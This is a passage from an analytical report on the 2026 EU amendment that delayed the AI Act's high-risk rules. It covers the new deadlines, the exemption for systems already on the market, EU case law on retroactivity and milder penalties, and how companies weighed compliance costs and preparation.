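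Even after adoption, the amendment had to enter into force before it could change the deadlines. Angene (2026) wrote in *The Digital AI Omnibus* on 30 June that the original provisions would apply as written if lawmakers did not formally adopt the amendment before 2 August. The Council had adopted it on 29 June, but the old dates remained law until it entered into force on 27 July. On 26 July, the maker of a new recruitment tool still faced a deadline of 2 August, which the amendment moved to December 2027 the next day.

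A company could not have relied on the announcement of the deal either. EU courts protect expectations that rest on precise and unconditional assurances from an authority, and this deal still depended on votes in two institutions. A company that stopped preparing on 8 May was assuming that those votes would pass. That was a fairly safe assumption, but the company would have borne the loss if it had been wrong.

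No company could breach the high-risk rules between 29 April and 27 July, because neither version of the Act required anyone to comply with them before August. The amendment changed the deadline before it arrived, so it did not have to be backdated, and nobody has to work out which version applied to a sale in May or June.

### The exemption for systems already on the market

Many systems would have faced no new duties on 2 August even if the amendment had failed. Springlex's *AI systems already placed on the market or put into service* (2024) reproduces the original Article 111(2), which exempted high-risk systems on the market or in use before that date until their design changed significantly. The exemption covered all "operators", including both deployers and providers, so it protected a supermarket chain using an older recruitment tool and the company that made the tool. The exemption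 did not cover banned practices.

The amended article replaces the fixed date with "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". The wording is loose because Article 113 now gives two dates for the high-risk rules in that chapter. vbw's *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) interprets this as setting separate cut-offs for stand-alone and embedded systems, which is almost certainly what the lawmakers meant.

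The change also closed a gap for embedded systems, whose duties began a year after the exemption's original cut-off of 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The maker of a lift controller first sold in January 2027 would have had no high-risk duties at launch, but would have had to comply seven months later. Under the amended text, the exemption covers systems first sold before their duties start.

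#### What counts as the same system

The original article did not make clear whether the exemption covered a product line or only the copies already sold. EU product law normally applies to each unit separately, so a machine that leaves the factory after a deadline has to meet the new rules even if its maker sold identical machines the year before. Under that approach, a software company with 50 customers on 1 August 2026 might have needed a conformity assessment to supply the 51st.

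Under recital 39 of the amending law, the cut-off applies to the product line rather than to each unit, so one lawful sale before that date also covers later units of the same "type and model". A recital cannot override a law's articles, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording, and the European Parliament and Council present this one as a clarification.

The lawmakers did not say how the idea of a model applies to software that a company runs on its own servers and updates every week. Such software may only ever be one changing program, with no second unit, so its exemption depends mostly on what counts as a significant change.

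#### What counts as a significant change

Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". The Act's definition of that term, as given in Osborne Clarke's text of the law, covers a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the technical requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

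The definition is hard to apply to older systems. A tool first sold in March 2026 never had an initial conformity assessment, so its maker had no assessment in which to plan for later changes. It also never had to comply with the technical requirements, which makes it hard to say when a change affects its compliance. The sensible test is probably whether the change affects anything the requirements cover, such as accuracy, bias or human oversight. Replacing the program that scores applicants very likely would, but a new colour scheme would not. Retraining the same program on newer CVs is harder to classify, because it may alter the scores without altering anything an engineer would call the design.

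Recital 177 also mentions changes in a system's intended purpose, while Article 111(2) mentions only its design. If a company sold an exempt recruitment tool to universities to rank their applicants, without changing the program, the tool would stay exempt under a literal reading of the article. The recital implies that the exemption would end, and a court would probably follow it because the definition of a substantial modification also covers a new purpose.

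#### Systems for public authorities

High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. Recital 177 gives public accountability as the reason. Lawmakers kept that date when they moved the others, so public authorities and their suppliers now have two years and eight months, instead of four years, between the start of the duties for stand-alone systems and this deadline.

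A question-and-answer page from the European Commission gives 31 December 2030 instead, which would make an authority that relied on it five months late. That date comes from a different rule in the same article, which covers the EU's own large databases, such as those for visas and border control.

It is also unclear which systems are "intended" for public authorities. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. A recruitment tool that a software company advertises to town councils would clearly qualify. If a council buys a tool that the company markets only to retailers, the company could argue that it never intended public authorities to use it, though the council might still face questions about using it.

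### Two recruitment tools, three outcomes

Suppose one software company first sold its recruitment tool to private employers in March 2026, and a competitor first sold them a similar tool on 10 September 2026. The table compares the two companies' positions under the original Act, under the amendment as adopted, and under the same amendment if it had been published in the Official Journal on 25 September and entered into force on 28 September.

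| | Tool first sold in March 2026 | Tool first sold in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No amendment | Exempt until a significant design change on or after 2 August 2026 | All high-risk duties from the first sale |
| Amendment as adopted | Exempt until a significant design change on or after 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change on or after 2 December 2027 |
| Amendment in force on 28 September | Exempt throughout if the design stays the same | High-risk duties until 27 September, then probably exempt |

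Without an amendment, launching six months apart would have put the two companies under very different rules. The second would have had to meet all the requirements before its first sale. The first could have sold an untested tool to new customers, at least if the exemption covered the whole product line. But it would have had to keep the tool's design to stay exempt, because a new scoring program would probably have triggered all the requirements at once.

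Under the amendment as adopted, both tools have the same status. The September tool gains far more, since it would otherwise have had no exemption. The maker of the March tool gets 16 more months to redesign the product without losing the exemption. It could replace the entire scoring program in November 2027 and sell the new version for years afterwards if it sold the first copy of that version before 2 December.

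The first two rows of the table follow fairly directly from the text of the law. The third is partly conjecture, because it depends on what else the lawmakers would have written and on how courts would have applied principles they developed for other kinds of law.

### If the amendment had come in late September

The original high-risk rules would have applied for 57 days, from 2 August to 27 September. A company that sold the September tool on the 10th without a conformity assessment would have broken the law in force that day. The amendment would have ended the company's duties from 28 September, but would not automatically have made the earlier sale lawful.

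#### Whether lawmakers could have backdated the delay

The EU's main case on backdated laws concerned charges on Yugoslav wine. According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 25 January 1979* (1979), the German importer Racke objected to the charges on wine it had released from its customs warehouse in March 1973. A Commission regulation had extended the charges to this kind of wine for the first time. The regulation applied from 26 February, but it appeared in an issue of the Official Journal dated 9 March, which the publications office did not have on sale until 12 March.

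*Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz (Judgment)* quotes the Court's basic principle that authorities may not apply a measure to people who have had no opportunity to learn of it. A law therefore cannot normally take effect before its publication. The Court allows exceptions where the law's purpose requires them and lawmakers duly respect the legitimate expectations of those concerned. It also interprets a law as covering earlier events only if its wording, aims or structure clearly call for this.

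A backdated delay would have been easier to justify than a backdated charge, since it would have lifted a burden from the companies concerned. But a competitor that had paid for a conformity assessment in August would have lost an advantage, and an applicant scored by a program in early September would have lost the right to be told about the scoring.

In the wine case, the Commission told the Court that traders could hardly count on the old rules once telexes to national authorities and news reports had announced the change. Lawmakers might have used the same argument against the competitor, since a software company could hardly have counted on its rivals facing the August deadline after the publicity of 7 May. The argument works less well against job applicants, because few of them follow trilogues. A court would still probably have accepted eight weeks of backdating, because the lawmakers'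 stated aim was to avoid starting rules that nobody was ready to enforce.

The legislators would have had to write retroactive effect into the law, however. The adopted amendment has no clause backdating the high-risk delay because it didn't need one. If the Official Journal had published the same text in September, a provider could have argued that under the new Article 113 the rules "shall apply from" December 2027, and therefore not in any earlier period. That wording is a weak basis for retroactive effect, because the Court asks for clear signs of it. The Commission itself accepted in the wine case that amending a rule retroactively was unusual and needed special justification.

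#### Whether a fine would have survived

Even without backdating, the company might have escaped a fine. Under Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, if the law sets a lighter penalty after someone commits an offence, the lighter penalty applies. The rule, quoted in eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Principle lex posterior mitius*, mentions only criminal offences, but fines under the AI Act are generally administrative.

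*Judgment of the Court in Case C-544/23* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) shows when the rule covers administrative fines. In November 2015, the Slovak authorities found that a concrete lorry owned by the company BAJI Trans had missed the compulsory inspection of its tachograph, the device that records driving times. They fined the driver €200. In 2020, while the case was still in the courts, the EU allowed member states to exempt such lorries from having a tachograph, and Slovakia did so. The driver and the company argued that the fine should be cancelled.

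The Court held that a later, milder law can benefit someone who faces an administrative fine, on three conditions:

- The penalty must be criminal in substance, judged by the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.
- The new law must reflect a change in the legislature's view of whether the conduct deserves punishment, or how much.
- The conviction must not yet be final, and it is not final while an ordinary appeal is still possible.

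The AI Act's fines would probably meet the first condition. They are meant to punish and deter, and they can run to millions of euros, while the Slovak driver owed €200. The third condition would hardly have mattered, because no authority could have investigated a sale, imposed a fine and defended it through the courts in eight weeks.

The second condition is harder to meet. Slovakia had decided to stop punishing drivers of concrete lorries for this. A postponement, however, leaves the duty in the law and only changes when it starts, so an authority could argue that lawmakers still disapproved of selling untested recruitment tools. In a 2018 case, the Court refused to apply the milder-law principle to meat exporters who had made false declarations to obtain subsidies, even though the EU had since relaxed the subsidy rules. The EU had made the change for economic reasons, and it did not mean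 that lawmakers disapproved of false declarations any less.

The software company could reasonably have answered that the exporters had lied, which was wrong under either set of rules, whereas its own only offence would have been to sell before completing a procedure that the new law no longer required at that time. In recital 40, the lawmakers conclude that the difficulties did not justify keeping the August date. They seem to have changed their view of whether anyone should have to comply in September 2026. The company probably had the better argument, but the tachograph judgment does not settle the point.

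National law might have settled the question anyway, because member states write their own rules on penalties under the Act, within its limits, and some treat offenders more generously than the Charter requires. German law on administrative offences, for instance, generally applies the mildest version of a law that changes before the decision.

#### Who could have acted in the meantime

National market surveillance authorities, where they existed, would have been responsible for enforcing the rules against most recruitment tools. They could have demanded documents, ordered a company to withdraw its tool and started proceedings for a fine. They would also have had other parts of the Act to enforce. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that formal enforcement of the bans, the transparency duties and the AI literacy rule began on the same day.

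An order to withdraw the tool would have made little sense after 28 September, because the company could lawfully have put it back on sale. Authorities would have known this in August, with the amendment already on its way. Most would presumably have taken no action against recruitment tools, though the Commission could not have told them to ignore a law that applied.

Rejected applicants could have complained to the authority under Article 85 of the Act, but the Act gives nobody a right to damages. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. An applicant seeking damages would therefore have had to sue under national law, for example by arguing that the employer had breached a duty meant to protect applicants. The applicant would also have had to show a loss, which would have been difficult for someone who had learned only that a program was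 scoring their CV.

Other claimants had somewhat better prospects. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective court actions. This could have helped borrowers against the maker of an unassessed credit-scoring tool, but job applicants may not count as consumers. In some countries, including Germany, a compliant competitor could have tried to stop the sales under unfair competition law. The supermarket chain might have had a contract claim if its supplier had promised a tool that met all legal requirements.

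The Charter's rule on milder penalties would not have helped the company against any of them, because the Court applies it only to criminal law and penalties of a criminal nature. A claim for damages over an unlawful sale in September could therefore have survived even after the fine no longer applied, unless lawmakers had backdated the delay.

#### The tool's status afterwards

Recital 39 would have caused a further problem, because it ties the exemption for a product line to a unit that the provider "lawfully" placed on the market or put into service. Without a conformity assessment, the company's first sale on 10 September would have been unlawful, so the tool might not have qualified, even though the article itself requires only a sale before the cut-off.

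The company could have solved this by selling a unit after 28 September and before 2 December 2027. Any sale in that period would have been lawful, and one lawful unit is enough to exempt the whole model. A company that broke the rules in September could therefore have ended up with the same permanent exemption as one that launched in October.

### Earlier late postponements

The EU had changed deadlines at short notice before. In the closest cases, lawmakers usually finished in time, though with little to spare. In one case they finished late and had to backdate the relief.

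| Rules | Old date | New law in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 26 May 2020 | 24 April 2020 | 32 days early |
| Deforestation | 30 December 2024 | 26 December 2024 | 4 days early |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 6 days early |
| Pension funds' derivatives | 17 August 2018 | 17 June 2019 | 10 months late |

The medical device delay was the quickest. The Commission proposed it on 3 April 2020, as hospitals and manufacturers struggled with the pandemic, and it was law three weeks later. The AI amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. The main difference was that the 2020 law did little besides postpone, and hardly anyone objected to it. A separate law containing only the new high-risk dates might have passed about as quickly in 2026, but Parliament's negotiators would have had less leverage over Annex I.

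The deforestation rules are a closer parallel. They require importers of goods such as cocoa and timber to show that nobody cleared forest to produce them. In October 2024 the Commission proposed a one-year delay. Parliament supported it, but in November it also voted to add a category of countries whose goods would face almost no checks. The Council rejected the category, and the dispute held up the delay, which both sides wanted, for three weeks until Parliament dropped its demand on 3 December. In the AI talks, Parliament kept its demand and the Council conceded on machinery.

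In December 2025 lawmakers postponed the deforestation rules for another year, again within days of the deadline. Makers of recruitment tools may have noticed that fixed dates do not prevent a second delay.

The case of pension funds in 2018 is the best guide to what a September amendment might have looked like. EU law requires many traders in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something like an interest rate, to settle them through a clearing house. Pension funds had a temporary exemption, but it expired on 16 August 2018 while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating its renewal, so the clearing duty applied to them from the next day. In July, anticipating this, the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national financial regulators, said it expected them not to prioritise enforcement against the funds.

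The renewal entered into force ten months later. The lawmakers added a sentence waiving the clearing duty for contracts that pension funds had made between 17 August 2018 and 16 June 2019. If the AI amendment had been late, they could have written a similar exemption for high-risk systems sold from 2 August 2026. That exemption would have been more open to challenge, because the AI Act's duties partly protect job applicants and borrowers, who would have lost rights they had already acquired.

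## How companies prepared for an uncertain date

Between the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 and the amendment of 27 July 2026, the maker of a new stand-alone high-risk system could stop preparing and wait, prepare in full for 2 August, or start with the tasks it would have to do whether or not the deadline moved. Journalists reported that companies were stopping, while most advisers told them to continue in some form. Hardly any sources named a company that had done either, so it is uncertain how common each choice was.

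### Stopping work

Politico reported in December 2025 that companies were freezing their compliance work. According to *'Pure Regulatory Chaos'*, the law firm Cooley's summary of the article, the rules had to be amended, and the amendment might not pass before August. Patrick Van Eecke, a partner at the firm, warned that any work done at that point could be wasted. The summary also calls the Commission's proposal a "decision to pause" part of the Act. The Commission had no power to make that decision, and a manager who believed otherwise would have stopped work on a false assumption.

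Some governments also had doubts about the timing. *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 3 December that they had asked what would happen if the amendment did not pass before the deadline. A month later, *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described slower investment in compliance and an unsettled market for specialists in AI governance, still a new profession. Some governments were suggesting retroactive fixes, which gave companies another reason to wait, since lawmakers might later excuse them for not complying.

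Companies that started late could do little to prepare. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, estimates that a company needs six to twelve months to implement a single technical standard. A company that had done nothing by 29 April had 95 days left, and most of the standards did not exist yet. A company that could launch its product before 2 August had less to prepare, because of the exemption for systems already on the market.

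Some organisations may have had no compliance work to pause. In an interview summarised by the Future of Life Institute, Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association said that many universities might have to "change everything" about how they use AI. He worried that academics who use ChatGPT to assess students' work could break the Act's rules even if their university never bought a marking tool. He said universities with official tools would also have trouble complying, and he expected little clarity until the Commission published its guidelines.

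Banks also have a lot at stake, because credit scoring is on the high-risk list. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported on 22 June that banks welcomed the extra time, though they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August. Their relief suggests that they had work left to do, but it doesn't show that they had stopped preparing.

A few companies abandoned projects, according to DIGITALEUROPE's head, Bonefeld-Dahl. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) describes a manufacturer whose production lines kept shutting down at night because animals set off the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, looked at what the AI Act would require, and dropped the project. She does not name the company and was arguing for looser rules. The camera was probably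 an embedded system, so its maker would have had until August 2027 to comply under the original Act. If so, the cost of complying was a more likely reason to stop than the uncertain date.

### Carrying on

Companies had reason to prepare in full because the August deadline was the law and might have remained so. Bertuzzi's January article also mentions experts who thought early movers gained an advantage over competitors, so companies might be better off preparing despite the expected delay.

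The best-documented cases of early preparation are the companies that signed the AI Pact, a promise to the Commission to meet some of the Act's requirements ahead of time. Commission staff surveyed them in September 2025 because they had already begun to comply, according to a staff document published by the Council of the EU. The document does not name the companies that replied, and a pledge to meet some requirements early is much less than full preparation. After the April talks failed, Kim van Sparrentak said European companies that "did their homework" now faced chaos, as Bracy reports, but she gave no examples.

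One compromise was to start with the tasks needed under either date. Casovan, who runs the AI governance centre of the privacy association IAPP, said the answer to whether her readers should stop counting on an extension was "complicated". She advised them to work on parts of the Act that the Omnibus left unchanged, for example by getting tools for marking AI output ready for August.

According to IT Brief UK, Elianne Anemaat of the consultancy ADC said that organisations which waited for every guideline to be final would "create unnecessary extra work for themselves", because they might later have to revisit their software, suppliers and internal processes. ADC sells advice on this preparation, so it had an interest in clients starting soon. Her argument is still plausible for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as choosing a supplier that will not share its documentation.

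### What lawyers told their clients

On 29 April, the morning the talks broke down, Angene of the law firm DLA Piper told employers that use AI for decisions about staff to keep preparing for 2 August. This was the safest advice, since no other date had legal force. On 22 June she added that the new dates were widely expected to be adopted and published in July, before the deadline. She last updated the page on 10 August, two weeks after the new dates had become law, and the original advice was still at the top.

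After the deal of 7 May, other firms put more weight on the new dates. In *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*, Loyens & Loeff described "practical relief" and thought the extra time would most help companies still classifying their systems or waiting for standards. The firm reminded clients that Parliament and the Council still had to adopt the text. It also warned that some duties were stricter than the Commission had proposed, such as registering systems that a provider considers exempt, and that the new bans might require companies to review their internal controls.

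By late May, some lawyers were presenting the agreed dates almost as settled. Lewis Silkin (2026) promised clients "the new timelines for compliance" on 29 May. Arthur Cox, an Irish firm, wrote that the Commission's draft guidelines had "confirmed" the revised timeline. Draft guidelines cannot change the date in a regulation, and the old deadline remained law for another two months. A client who read only these pages could have stopped work in May without realising that the new dates still depended on two more votes.

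Once the amendment was in force, that risk disappeared and lawyers turned to the risk that companies would delay their preparations. Steptoe told clients that the extra time "should not slow organizations' compliance efforts" and recommended that they assess their systems, decide which gaps to close first, and then put governance, documentation, testing and monitoring in place.

Law firms earn fees from compliance work, which may explain some of this enthusiasm for continuing to prepare. They also have more to lose from advising a client to wait, if the old date then holds, than from advising it to prepare too early. But Van Eecke also works for a law firm, and his warning about wasted work did little to promote its services.

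### What surveys measured

In 2025 the Commission consulted companies in several ways about their difficulties with the AI Act. According to the staff document published by the Council of the EU, a call for evidence on the whole Digital Omnibus, with 512 responses, and a round table on 16 September produced similar complaints. The document gives figures for three other consultations:

| Consultation | Dates | Respondents | Main difficulties |
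|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation on AI strategy | 9 April to 4 June | Companies developing AI, among others | Lack of standards, guidance or other tools (62 replies from developers) |
| Panel of small and medium-sized companies | 4 September to 16 October | 106 companies | Unclear scope and rules (30%), access to standards and guidance (18%) |
| Survey of AI Pact signatories | 16 to 30 September | 44 companies | Unclear requirements and lack of guidance (75%), late standards (52.5%) |

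These surveys covered obstacles, and the published results do not show how many companies were ready or expected to be. They all ended before the Commission proposed the delay in November, so they can't show how companies reacted to it. The respondents chose to take part, and the AI Pact signatories had volunteered to comply early, so they were probably better prepared than most. Nearly half of them had more than 750 employees.

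Evidence on readiness is therefore limited. Surveys by vendors of compliance tools would not solve this problem, because vendors profit when managers feel unprepared.

The small-company panel is still useful because its members had more trouble working out which rules applied to them than getting standards or guidance. Hacker and colleagues similarly describe companies that struggled to find compliance information when they built on open-source models. Even with a later deadline, companies would still have to work out whether their products are high-risk.

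*Wer nicht wagt, der nicht gewinnt?*, an appliedAI Institute for Europe study funded by Bavaria's digital ministry, examined how many German AI start-ups had high-risk products. Researchers used a language model to classify 628 start-ups, then checked the results by hand. They could not classify 69, because too little information was public or because the answer depended on how customers used the product. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk.

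That is well above the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, but the study counted start-ups rather than applications. The researchers classified each start-up by its riskiest use, so a company with one recruitment tool and nine harmless products counts as high-risk. They finished before the Commission published its draft guidelines on classification, and they warn that both the model and the reviewers will have made mistakes. The study still suggests that far more start-ups had something to prepare than the Commission's percentage implied.

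### What compliance was expected to cost

Cost estimates for a single company ranged from about €10,000 to €600,000. They differed mostly because some included the cost of setting up a quality management system and others assumed the company already had one.

| Estimate | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases | A provider that follows standard business procedures | Commission's 2021 impact assessment |
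| €23,850 to €40,400 | One high-risk system | Attributed to the Commission |
| €216,000 to €319,000 | One product in its first year at a company with 50 employees | 2021 study for the Commission |
| €320,000 to €600,000 | Initial costs at a company with 50 workers | DIGITALEUROPE |

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) records an early dispute over whether to count the quality management system in estimates of compliance costs. Ben Mueller, of the Center for Data Innovation, included it because it costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI already had one, and they thought counting it would be "misleading". Both could be right about different companies, since a medical device maker already has such a system, while a start-up with a recruitment tool may have to build one from nothing.

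The range of €23,850 to €40,400 is harder to trace. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, describes it as the extra cost of certain high-risk systems and attributes it to the Commission, but it does not appear in the AI chapter of the staff document that accompanied the Omnibus. The appliedAI Institute for Europe traces a much higher range, €216,000 to €319,000, to a 2021 study by Renda and colleagues for the Commission. The lower range may come from the same study, but that is unconfirmed, and a start-up would need to know what it includes before budgeting on it.

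Bonefeld-Dahl calls DIGITALEUROPE's upper figure of €600,000 an initial cost, but her footnote shows that it combines €200,000 for certification, €100,000 for staff and €300,000 in annual operating costs. She then adds running costs of up to €150,000 a year, so some expenses may be counted twice.

Her association's best-known number has no published basis. After the April talks failed, she told Bracy that the EU could still avoid "up to 31 billion euros in unnecessary compliance costs". Her March article has €31 billion in the headline, but the text does not mention or explain the figure. The text gives DIGITALEUROPE's estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year. At that rate, €31 billion would cover more than nine years of complying with the entire Act, so moving some products to sectoral law could not have saved that much in a year.

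A similar number caused an argument in 2021, when the Center for Data Innovation wrote that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose researchers worked on the Commission's cost study, called the calculation "factually incorrect". According to CEPS, the Center had taken a 17% overhead from the study and probably applied it to all investment in AI, although the main costs fall on high-risk systems. CEPS added that the Center had ignored that companies would do some of the work anyway. There is no evidence that DIGITALEUROPE reused this estimate, but its own figure deserves no more trust because it came without a method.

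The Commission's total for all providers of high-risk systems is much lower, at €100 million to €500 million a year plus about €100 million for verification. Officials estimated in the staff document published by the Council of the EU that these costs would be 34% higher without standards. Waiting for the standards would therefore save companies between €68 million and €204 million a year.

The 34% comes from the AI Pact survey. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13.33% expected 50% to 80%, 26.67% expected 20% to 50%, and the rest gave no figure. Those percentages are consistent with either 15 or 30 respondents, of whom only 9 or 18 gave an estimate. The average is 34% if one takes the middle of each range, uses 80% for the highest group, and counts everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Among companies that did give a figure, the average is about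 57%. The officials may therefore have understated the saving, though so few replies are weak evidence. They wrote that no reliable calculation of compliance costs existed, because most of the Act did not apply yet.

### A company with four systems

The following example shows how a company could have weighed its options on 29 April 2026. All the figures are illustrative assumptions.

A software company plans to launch four new stand-alone systems in mid-August 2026. It expects to redesign all of them in early 2028, so it will have to comply by then even if lawmakers postpone the rules. It already has a quality management system.

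- Full preparation costs €40,000 per system, close to the top of the range attributed to the Commission.
- Of this, €15,000 pays for lasting work, such as taking an inventory, classifying the systems and documenting them. The other €25,000 pays for testing and the conformity assessment.
- If the company tests its systems before the standards exist, it will later have to spend another €10,000 per system on repeating some of the tests.
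- If the old date holds and the company has done nothing, rushed work and late launches cost it an extra €40,000 per system. If it has finished the lasting work, they cost it €20,000.

Preparing in full costs a company €200,000 whatever lawmakers do, which covers €160,000 of work and €40,000 of repeated tests. Waiting costs €160,000 if the delay passes in time, because the company tests once, using the standards, but €360,000 if it doesn't. Doing the lasting work first costs €160,000 if the delay passes in time and €280,000 if it doesn't.

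The table gives the average cost of each course, weighted by the chance that the delay passes in time.

| Chance of a timely delay | Prepare in full | Lasting work first | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €200,000 | €280,000 | €360,000 |
| 50% | €200,000 | €220,000 | €260,000 |
| 70% | €200,000 | €196,000 | €220,000 |
| 80% | €200,000 | €184,000 | €200,000 |
| 90% | €200,000 | €172,000 | €180,000 |
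| 100% | €200,000 | €160,000 | €160,000 |

If the company can only prepare in full or wait, it should prepare in full when the chance of a delay is below 80%. If it can also do the lasting work first, it should prepare in full when the chance is below about 67% and do the lasting work first when it is higher. Waiting is never the single cheapest option in this table, though it ties for cheapest if the delay is certain. Borrowing costs can make it the cheapest by a small margin. At 5% interest, spending €60,000 sixteen months early costs about €4,000, so waiting is cheapest once the chance of a delay exceeds 95%.

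The results depend heavily on how much testing the company would have to repeat. If the repeated testing cost €20,000 per system instead of €10,000, the company should stop preparing in full at a 50% chance of delay.

The best choice also depends on whether the company plans to redesign its four systems. If it never meant to change them, a delay adopted in time would leave them permanently exempt, and the company could skip the work altogether. It should then prepare in full if the chance of delay is below 44%, do the lasting work first if it is between 44% and 57%, and wait if it is above 57%. Waiting is therefore much more attractive for companies whose products seldom change.

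The example leaves out fines because the company would delay its launch rather than sell unlawfully. A company willing to sell unlawfully would have to account for a possible fine. The example also leaves out customers who ask for proof of compliance, and including them would favour preparing early.

On 29 April, a manager could reasonably have put the chance of a timely delay above or below two-thirds. Parliament and the Council wanted the same dates, but they had little time and were still arguing about Annex I. After the 7 May deal, the chance was clearly higher. A company with these costs should then have finished its inventory and documentation and postponed most of its testing, even though the old deadline was still law.

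### Which work kept its value

The delay changed the value of some tasks much more than others.

| Work finished before the delay | Value afterwards |
|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Kept, since the bans and transparency duties also require companies to know what they use |
| Classification of stand-alone systems | Mostly kept, though the final guidelines could change borderline cases |
| Technical documentation | Mostly kept, though more companies may now use a simplified form |
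| Quality management procedures | Mostly kept, with possible changes to match EN 18286 |
| Tests for bias, accuracy and data quality | Possibly needs repeating once the standards arrive |
| Conformity assessment | Possibly needs repeating where it relies on those tests |
| Plan for monitoring after sale | Possibly needs adjusting to the Commission's guidance, due by September 2027 |

An inventory is useful only if the company keeps it up to date. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a large European carmaker whose employees build 300 new AI apps every week on an in-house platform. She fears that the Act could treat each app as a new generative model. That is doubtful, because an app built on an existing model is normally a system rather than a new model. But the carmaker still needs a way to notice when one of those apps starts ranking job applicants.

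Companies need to repeat the classification for the same reason. The appliedAI Institute for Europe advises start-ups to classify their products early in development and to check again whenever the product or its use changes. Many start-ups sell to several industries, so a new customer alone can make a product high-risk.

Companies that had reviewed their supplier contracts also benefited from the amendment. Steptoe explains that if a customer modifies a system enough to become its legal provider, the original maker must now share the technical documentation needed for the assessment, disclose known weaknesses and give targeted access for testing. The maker can avoid these duties by specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, so a company that wants to adapt a general tool for recruitment has reason to check for such a clause before it buys.

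Makers of AI for machines were the most likely to find that their early work no longer fitted, because the requirements will now come through machinery law. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, had a similar worry about the standards. Casovan quotes him as hoping that lawmakers would leave the structure of the high-risk rules alone, since changing it would "invalidate some of the foundations" of several years' work.

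Companies cannot hold back on tests indefinitely. The Commission may not cite the standard on risk management until about August 2027, four months before the new deadline for stand-alone systems. *Making digital regulation work* allows six to twelve months to implement one standard, so a company that waits for the final version would probably be late. To meet the deadline, it would have to start from the public draft and accept that some details may change.

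## Whether large technology firms gained

Critics of the AI Omnibus often named large technology firms as the winners, but they were making separate claims, any of which could be true without the others. The Green negotiator Kim van Sparrentak said the firms gained from the failure of the April talks. Others said they gained from the postponement that followed on 7 May. Social Democrats in the German parliament wrote about the exemption for products, which they expected to suit foreign companies better than European ones.

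### The failed talks

"Big Tech is probably popping champagne," van Sparrentak said on 29 April in the Greens/EFA press release about the breakdown. She did not explain why. The breakdown could have helped large firms by sparing them a duty or by hurting their smaller competitors more.

The failed trilogue gave large technology firms no relief, because the August deadline stayed in the law and they wanted it moved. CCIA Europe (2026), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Uber according to Euronews, had asked in January for more realistic, fixed dates. heise online reports that Ben Brake, director of the platforms' association DOT Europe, called the breakdown a setback for the digital economy and urged the negotiators to resume quickly. Lobbyists' public statements don't always reflect their views, but Brake's is consistent with what large firms had been asking for.

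The uncertainty may well have been harder on small companies, since a large firm can pay lawyers to plan for two possible deadlines. But companies had faced it since November 2025, and the failed April trilogue prolonged it by eight days. Few customers are likely to have changed supplier during those extra days.

One change between the April draft and the final law might have helped large firms such as Apple, Google and Samsung, which all sell connected devices. AI in a device that needs an outside assessment only for its cybersecurity no longer counts as high-risk by the product route. The gain is probably small, because little of the AI in a phone or smart speaker has a safety function. There is also no evidence that these companies brought about the change, or that it depended on the failure of the April trilogue.

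Van Sparrentak's champagne claim is therefore probably wrong. Successive drafts from the week after 29 April and records of who met the negotiators would show whether large firms used the extra time. She also blamed "a handful of German companies", and that claim is better supported, since the machinery exemption resulted from that week's negotiations.

### Who sells stand-alone systems

Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported on 7 May that critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech". That accusation concerns both who benefited and who caused the delay.

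A later deadline for stand-alone systems benefits only companies that sell or use them. There seems to be no public count of those companies by size or nationality. The closest is the appliedAI Institute's finding that about a quarter of the German AI start-ups it could classify had a high-risk product, which at least shows that small firms are well represented among them.

Large firms are in this market too. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, which sells tools for finding and ranking job candidates, and SAP sells recruitment software. The Act's high-risk category also includes recruitment systems that place targeted job advertisements, so it could cover Meta and Google, depending on how authorities treat a general advertising system that employers use for vacancies.

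Other large firms mainly use such systems on their own workers. In 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined a subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo €5 million (Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back*, 2026). The platform had used ratings to assign orders and shut workers out automatically. The AI Act lists allocating work by people's behaviour as high-risk, so platforms like Glovo gain 16 months before the Act's high-risk rules apply to them.

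Banks also gain from the delay, and they wanted it at least as much as large technology firms did. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a position paper from the financial industry association AFME, made postponing the high-risk deadline its highest priority.

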